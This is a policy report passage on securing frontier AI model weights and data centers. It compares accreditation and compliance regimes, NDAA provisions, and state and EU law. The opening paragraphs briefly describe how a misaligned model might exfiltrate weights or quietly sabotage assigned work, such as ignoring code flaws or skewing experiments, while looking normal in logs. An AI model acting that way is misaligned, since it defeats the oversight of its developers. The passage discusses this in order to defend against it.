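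The cap on outgoing data could protect the weights during that hour. At one megabit per second, an agent could send out 450 megabytes, or about 0.02 percent of two terabytes of weights. The cap works equally well against a spy and a model, which supports the view that defenses against state attackers cover much of the threat from misaligned models.

They do much less against sabotage by a model doing its assigned work. A model that deliberately ignores a flaw in code it is reviewing, or runs an experiment slightly wrong, stays within its permissions, and the logs show a normal job. Other reviewers can check samples of its work but may not be able to tell a deliberate fault from an accidental one, and companies use these models partly to avoid checking everything by hand.

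A company cannot vet a model once and then trust it for years, so OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes justifying each major training run separately. It calls for structured safety documents before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behavior that earlier evidence did not cover.

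## Who would certify AI facilities and enforce the rules

Safety cases, secure buildings and secure networks all need someone to assess them. Under most established standards, the assessor works outside the company and can take something valuable away from it.

| Rules | Who approves or inspects | What a company risks if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705, for SCIFs | A government accrediting official | Loss of accreditation, after which the room can no longer hold secrets |
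| FedRAMP, for cloud services | A federal agency, after an outside assessment | Loss of its authorization and its federal customers |
| National Industrial Security Program, for contractors with classified information | A Defense Department agency | Loss of its clearance; people who mishandle secrets can go to prison |
| Nuclear plant rules | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines, or suspension or loss of its license |
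| NERC CIP, for the power grid | An industry body that a federal commission oversees | Fines |
| The draft SL5 standard | The company's own security chief or site security manager | No outside penalty, since the standard is voluntary |

Under the SL5 draft, the company sets the thresholds that determine which models need protection, and its own official accredits the site. The company also decides which parts of the SCIF rules apply, because Thiergart and colleagues tie that choice to the threats it wants to stop. A company worried only about theft could therefore apply fewer rules than one that also feared sabotage, and both could call their sites accredited.

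Thiergart and colleagues' doubts about private vetting also apply to self-accreditation, because the company official who signs has passed only private vetting. That official also answers to executives who want the site to open on time. Self-accreditation lets a company start at once, but gives customers, competitors and the public little reason to trust the result.

### RAND's study of compliance regimes

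Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules to find what makes companies follow them. They count seven regimes but list eight, which cover chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear plants, contractors with classified information, defense contractors with sensitive unclassified data, cloud services, health care and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few were current employees of AI developers.

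Governments and industry groups created these regimes because they thought companies would spend too little on security on their own. On the power grid, one careless utility can endanger the rest. At a nuclear plant, most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. If a dangerous AI model were stolen, the developer would lose a product, but most of the harm would likewise fall on the public.

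The regimes that worked had four elements, and weakness in any one of them caused trouble.

| Element | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal powers, money and expert staff | The number of investigators for health data fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches increased |
| Security requirements | Clear standards for what companies must protect and how | Standards written by the electricity industry left out some recognized good practices |
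| Verification | Independent checks | Health regulators relied on self-assessments, then audited a sample and found that many organizations lacked basic safeguards |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or benefits that the regulator can withdraw | Some power companies did not fully follow the grid standards while these were voluntary; Congress made them enforceable in 2005 |

Regulators seldom use their harshest penalties. They usually give the company a list of faults and a deadline, and save fines and suspensions for serious or repeated failures. The threat of these penalties still gives the company a reason to meet the deadline.

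Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an AI regulator could inspect each one every year if it could hire people who understand the machines. This would be a large advantage over enforcement of the health data rules, which cover more than a million organizations, so officials can inspect only a few of them.

### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to govern the security of AI developers. The ratings in the table are their judgments, not measured results.

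| Option | Who has to comply | Expected security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law with a government regulator | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models agencies use | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| Certification by an industry group | Developers that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
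| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

Under the first option, Congress would give an institute in the Commerce Department power over security. The institute would sort developers by the computing used to train their models. Those above 10^26 operations would need a plan for stopping state attackers and would face regular audits and hostile tests by government teams. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 would face yearly audits, and those below 10^23 would certify themselves.

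These thresholds would soon need adjusting. If training methods keep improving as fast as they did up to 2023, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth as many two years later. The new model could then fall into the middle tier, even though a thief would want it just as much.

The fine for a critical violation would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would reach that limit after 38 days. The institute could also halt training or publish the developer's failures.

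The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Agencies can already use some frontier models through authorized clouds, but the developers do not have to apply all the same controls to the places where they build the models. The extension would close that gap only for developers that want federal business, and very strict rules might lead some of them to give up that business.

An industry group could write rules that fit the work, and its members might follow them more willingly. However, it would have trouble punishing a member that broke them. Mitch and colleagues suggest publishing failures, but a company that expects bad publicity may decline to join. Voluntary cooperation avoids this problem because the government could share intelligence, help vet staff and test a company's defenses without requiring it to meet a common standard.

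### Section 1513 and the suspended defense certification

Congress has already chosen something close to the second option for military AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), in the annual defense act that became law on December 18, 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. It should draw on NIST's publications and extend existing defense programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department must then write the requirements into its contracting rules.

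For the AI systems that attackers want most, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Contracts would therefore require some private developers to follow rules comparable to CNSSI 1253. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development.

The definition of a covered system includes the model's weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop it. If the Pentagon buys a model that a company also sells to other customers, the weights are the same, so the rules could apply to the company's main data centers. The rules probably wouldn't cover a model that the company keeps for its own research, even if it were more capable.

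Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the department owed Congress a status update by June 16, 2026. As of early December, neither the update nor the framework appeared to be public. CMMC began with a provision in the defense act for 2020 and took almost six years to enter contracts. At that pace, section 1513 would take effect in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

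Related provisions may produce guidance sooner. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1512 requires a security policy for the Defense Department's own AI. That section also called for a report to Congress by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

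CMMC, the program that section 1513 was supposed to extend, has lost much of its outside checking. Of its three levels, Level 1 requires a self-assessment, Level 2 allows either a self-assessment or an outside one, depending on the contract, and Level 3 requires a government assessment. On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, suspended the program's second phase, which would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment from November 10 (Department of War, 2026).

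National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that officials also ordered Level 3 requirements, which RAND cites at SL3, removed from solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors must still follow SP 800-171, but the department now relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks.

The department's main reason was cost. On the Department of War's website, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small companies. At a congressional hearing on November 18, the head of a five-person company said it was quoted almost $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Witnesses also complained that companies have to protect more information than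 they should because officials label too much of it as sensitive.

Host (2026) reports in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that the CMMC program was also short of assessors, with around 100 when experts thought it needed thousands.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half of respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies wants a program that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. A task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in effect at the November hearing.

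These complaints apply only partly to AI developers. A $200,000 assessment could ruin a company of five people but would hardly affect one that spends billions on data centers. Small suppliers of cooling parts or software could still struggle with the cost if a developer had to pass its security requirements down to them.

### How self-assessment works without an inspector

The pause leaves contractors to assess themselves. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that some contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

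The government can still punish a false score. In November 2026, two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had billed the government while failing to meet its security requirements. The alleged failures included missing security plans and use of a cloud service the companies had not checked. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government did not allege any particular breach.

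Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) explains that the case began with a whistleblower. An employee can notice a missing plan that an outside inspector may never hear about, so whistleblower protection is a cheap addition to any regime. But enforcement that relies on whistleblowers may come too late, since the alleged failures dated back to 2018 and a state could steal a model in less than eight years. The law used in this case also applies only to claims for government money, so it would not cover a developer that misjudged the security of a site it used only for its own business.

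### New standards from CAISI and RAND

Outside assessors would need a standard to test an AI data center against. Two candidates are RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from CAISI, NIST's center for AI standards. Both are on the agenda of NIST's July 2026 workshop.

CAISI's framework did not appear to be public by early December. CAISI writes guidance and tests models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot make a company adopt a standard. Its framework would become binding only if a contract, a regulator or a new law required it, as has happened with earlier NIST publications.

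RAND's SL3 standard is the easier one to certify soon because its controls are already published, assessors know many of the NIST controls it adapts, and its measures do not depend on chips that are not yet on sale. RAND would still need a body to accredit the assessors, settle disputes and withdraw certificates. Without one, two companies could both claim SL3 after very different checks.

A certificate for SL3 would also have to state that it covers only the measures RAND recommends against organized criminals and insiders. Customers might otherwise mistakenly take it as proof that the company could stop an attack by a leading state.

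### State and European law

Most of the binding US law on frontier developers comes from the states, and it relies heavily on documents the companies write. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, in which they must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers. The law does not set a security level, so a company can promise little and still comply.

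California's incident reporting rules count theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it for research, the developer might not have to report the theft under this part of the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. A secure building costs far more than that, so publicity may do more than fines to make companies comply.

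Illinois adds an outside check that the other two states lack. Its SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful these audits are will depend on what the auditors test. If they check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework may pass.

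The European Union goes further on security. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups not working for a state. RAND would put most of these attackers in OC3. The company must also report serious security breaches, including theft of the weights, within five days.

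The code does not require certification by an outside body. But the European Commission can demand information and, since August 2026, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. The Commission still has to decide what counts as "adequate" protection for an AI data center, and probably few of its staff have experience securing one.

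### Pending bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals for a federal regulator but has not passed any. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is separate from RAND's similarly named plan, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

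These powers mainly concern what a model can do. A review just before release would come too late to stop a thief from copying the weights during training. Evaluators who worked inside a company could more easily notice poor security, if the law let them examine it.

The proposals will probably have to be reintroduced, because any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The new leaders have not agreed on whether to create a special committee for AI. Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster.

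The next defense act could also include security provisions. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House has passed its version of the act, but the Senate had not begun debate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version would extend a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and without it a developer might hesitate to warn others about an attack.

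### Naming data centers as critical infrastructure

Some specialists want the government to treat AI data centers as critical infrastructure, like power plants and water systems. A 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors and gives each a lead agency. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes adding AI data centers as a 17th sector, under the cybersecurity agency CISA, with federal standards for physical and computer security.

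The think tank New America says NSM-22 designated data centers as a critical part of US infrastructure, while American Security Project says they have no designation. Data centers are not a separate critical infrastructure sector, but many fall under existing sectors such as information technology. Both groups say the result is a lack of security requirements written for AI sites.

A separate sector would put one agency in charge of studying threats and leading the response to an attack. The American Security Project argues that no agency has that job now, and that no general federal rule requires background checks for AI data center workers. Companies also rarely report physical intrusions, so the government may not know how common they are.

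Designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure would not by itself create binding rules. Chemical plants are part of a critical infrastructure sector, but CISA lost its power to enforce their security standards in 2023, when Congress let the law authorizing them expire. An AI sector would need a similar law and money for inspectors. Some operators that already answer to one agency might also have to answer to a second.

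The American Security Project's proposal aims mainly to prevent interruptions, whereas most work on model weights aims to prevent theft. The organization wants spare data centers that can take over when one fails, because agencies and hospitals increasingly rely on AI services. Every extra site that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so rules for a new sector would have to balance reliable service against the risk of theft.

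### The argument over binding rules

Supporters of binding rules point to competition between developers. A company that slows its research to protect its weights may lose customers to one that does not, and Anthropic has already made some of its higher security levels depend on what its competitors do. A law requiring the same measures from everyone would reduce the careful company's disadvantage. Smaller steps can also help. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues that security rules in defense contracts give suppliers a market reason to build protections in from the start.

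Opponents answer that a US law would not bind Chinese developers, so it could remove the disadvantage among US companies but leave them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Strict rules may also favor rich companies over new ones. Mitch and colleagues add that AI, unlike the industries they studied, has no record of security failures causing great public harm. Legislators would therefore have to set expensive requirements based on forecasts, and a wrong requirement might stay in force for years.

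The case for binding rules is strongest where a theft would harm many people outside the company and where a measure has a known benefit. It is weaker for measures that nobody has tested, such as shielding every rack by 100 decibels. A law could immediately require annual inspections, simulated attacks and prompt reports of stolen weights, and leave the details of SL5 to a standard that experts can revise. The results would give legislators better evidence before they made the more expensive measures compulsory.

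Some companies want outside checks even when the government does not require them. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which 78 percent of defense contractors were still working toward certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. Redspin, which ran the survey, works in CMMC assessment, so its sample may overrepresent companies that favor certification. Many contractors also work for larger firms that may still require a certificate. Frontier AI developers rarely have customers with that much influence over them.

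### Evidence that certification improves security

Breaches of certified systems show that certification can fail, but not whether those systems would have done worse without it. The number of certificates issued does not show this either. The most direct evidence would come from having the same hostile team attack certified and uncertified sites and comparing the results.

The Defense Department could run such a comparison during the CMMC pause. Companies that seek certificates may already be more careful than others, so the department should choose by lottery which volunteers get an outside assessment first. Government testers who did not know which companies had been assessed could then try to break into both groups. If they succeeded against 60 percent of the unassessed companies and 40 percent of the assessed ones, the department would need about 95 companies in each group to have an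 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It has more than enough contractors to fill both groups.

There are too few frontier developers for the same experiment. A regulator could instead test each developer before certification, soon afterward and a year later. The measurements should include how far the testers got, how long the security team took to notice the testers and how many faults the company fixed. If performance improved just before each audit and then declined, certification would mostly measure preparation for the audit.

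The assessors need testing as well. A company could secretly plant harmless faults, such as an old key that still works or an unlocked server rack, and count how many the assessors found. Assessors with an 80 percent chance of finding each fault would find all five at a site with five faults only about a third of the time. Two teams could also assess the same site separately. If they reached different results, the certificate would depend too much on who did the work.

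Regulators should publish combined audit results, including failures, without revealing weaknesses at any one site. Such results are scarce for existing regimes, but an AI regime could collect them from the first audit, while there are still few enough sites to measure all of them the same way.
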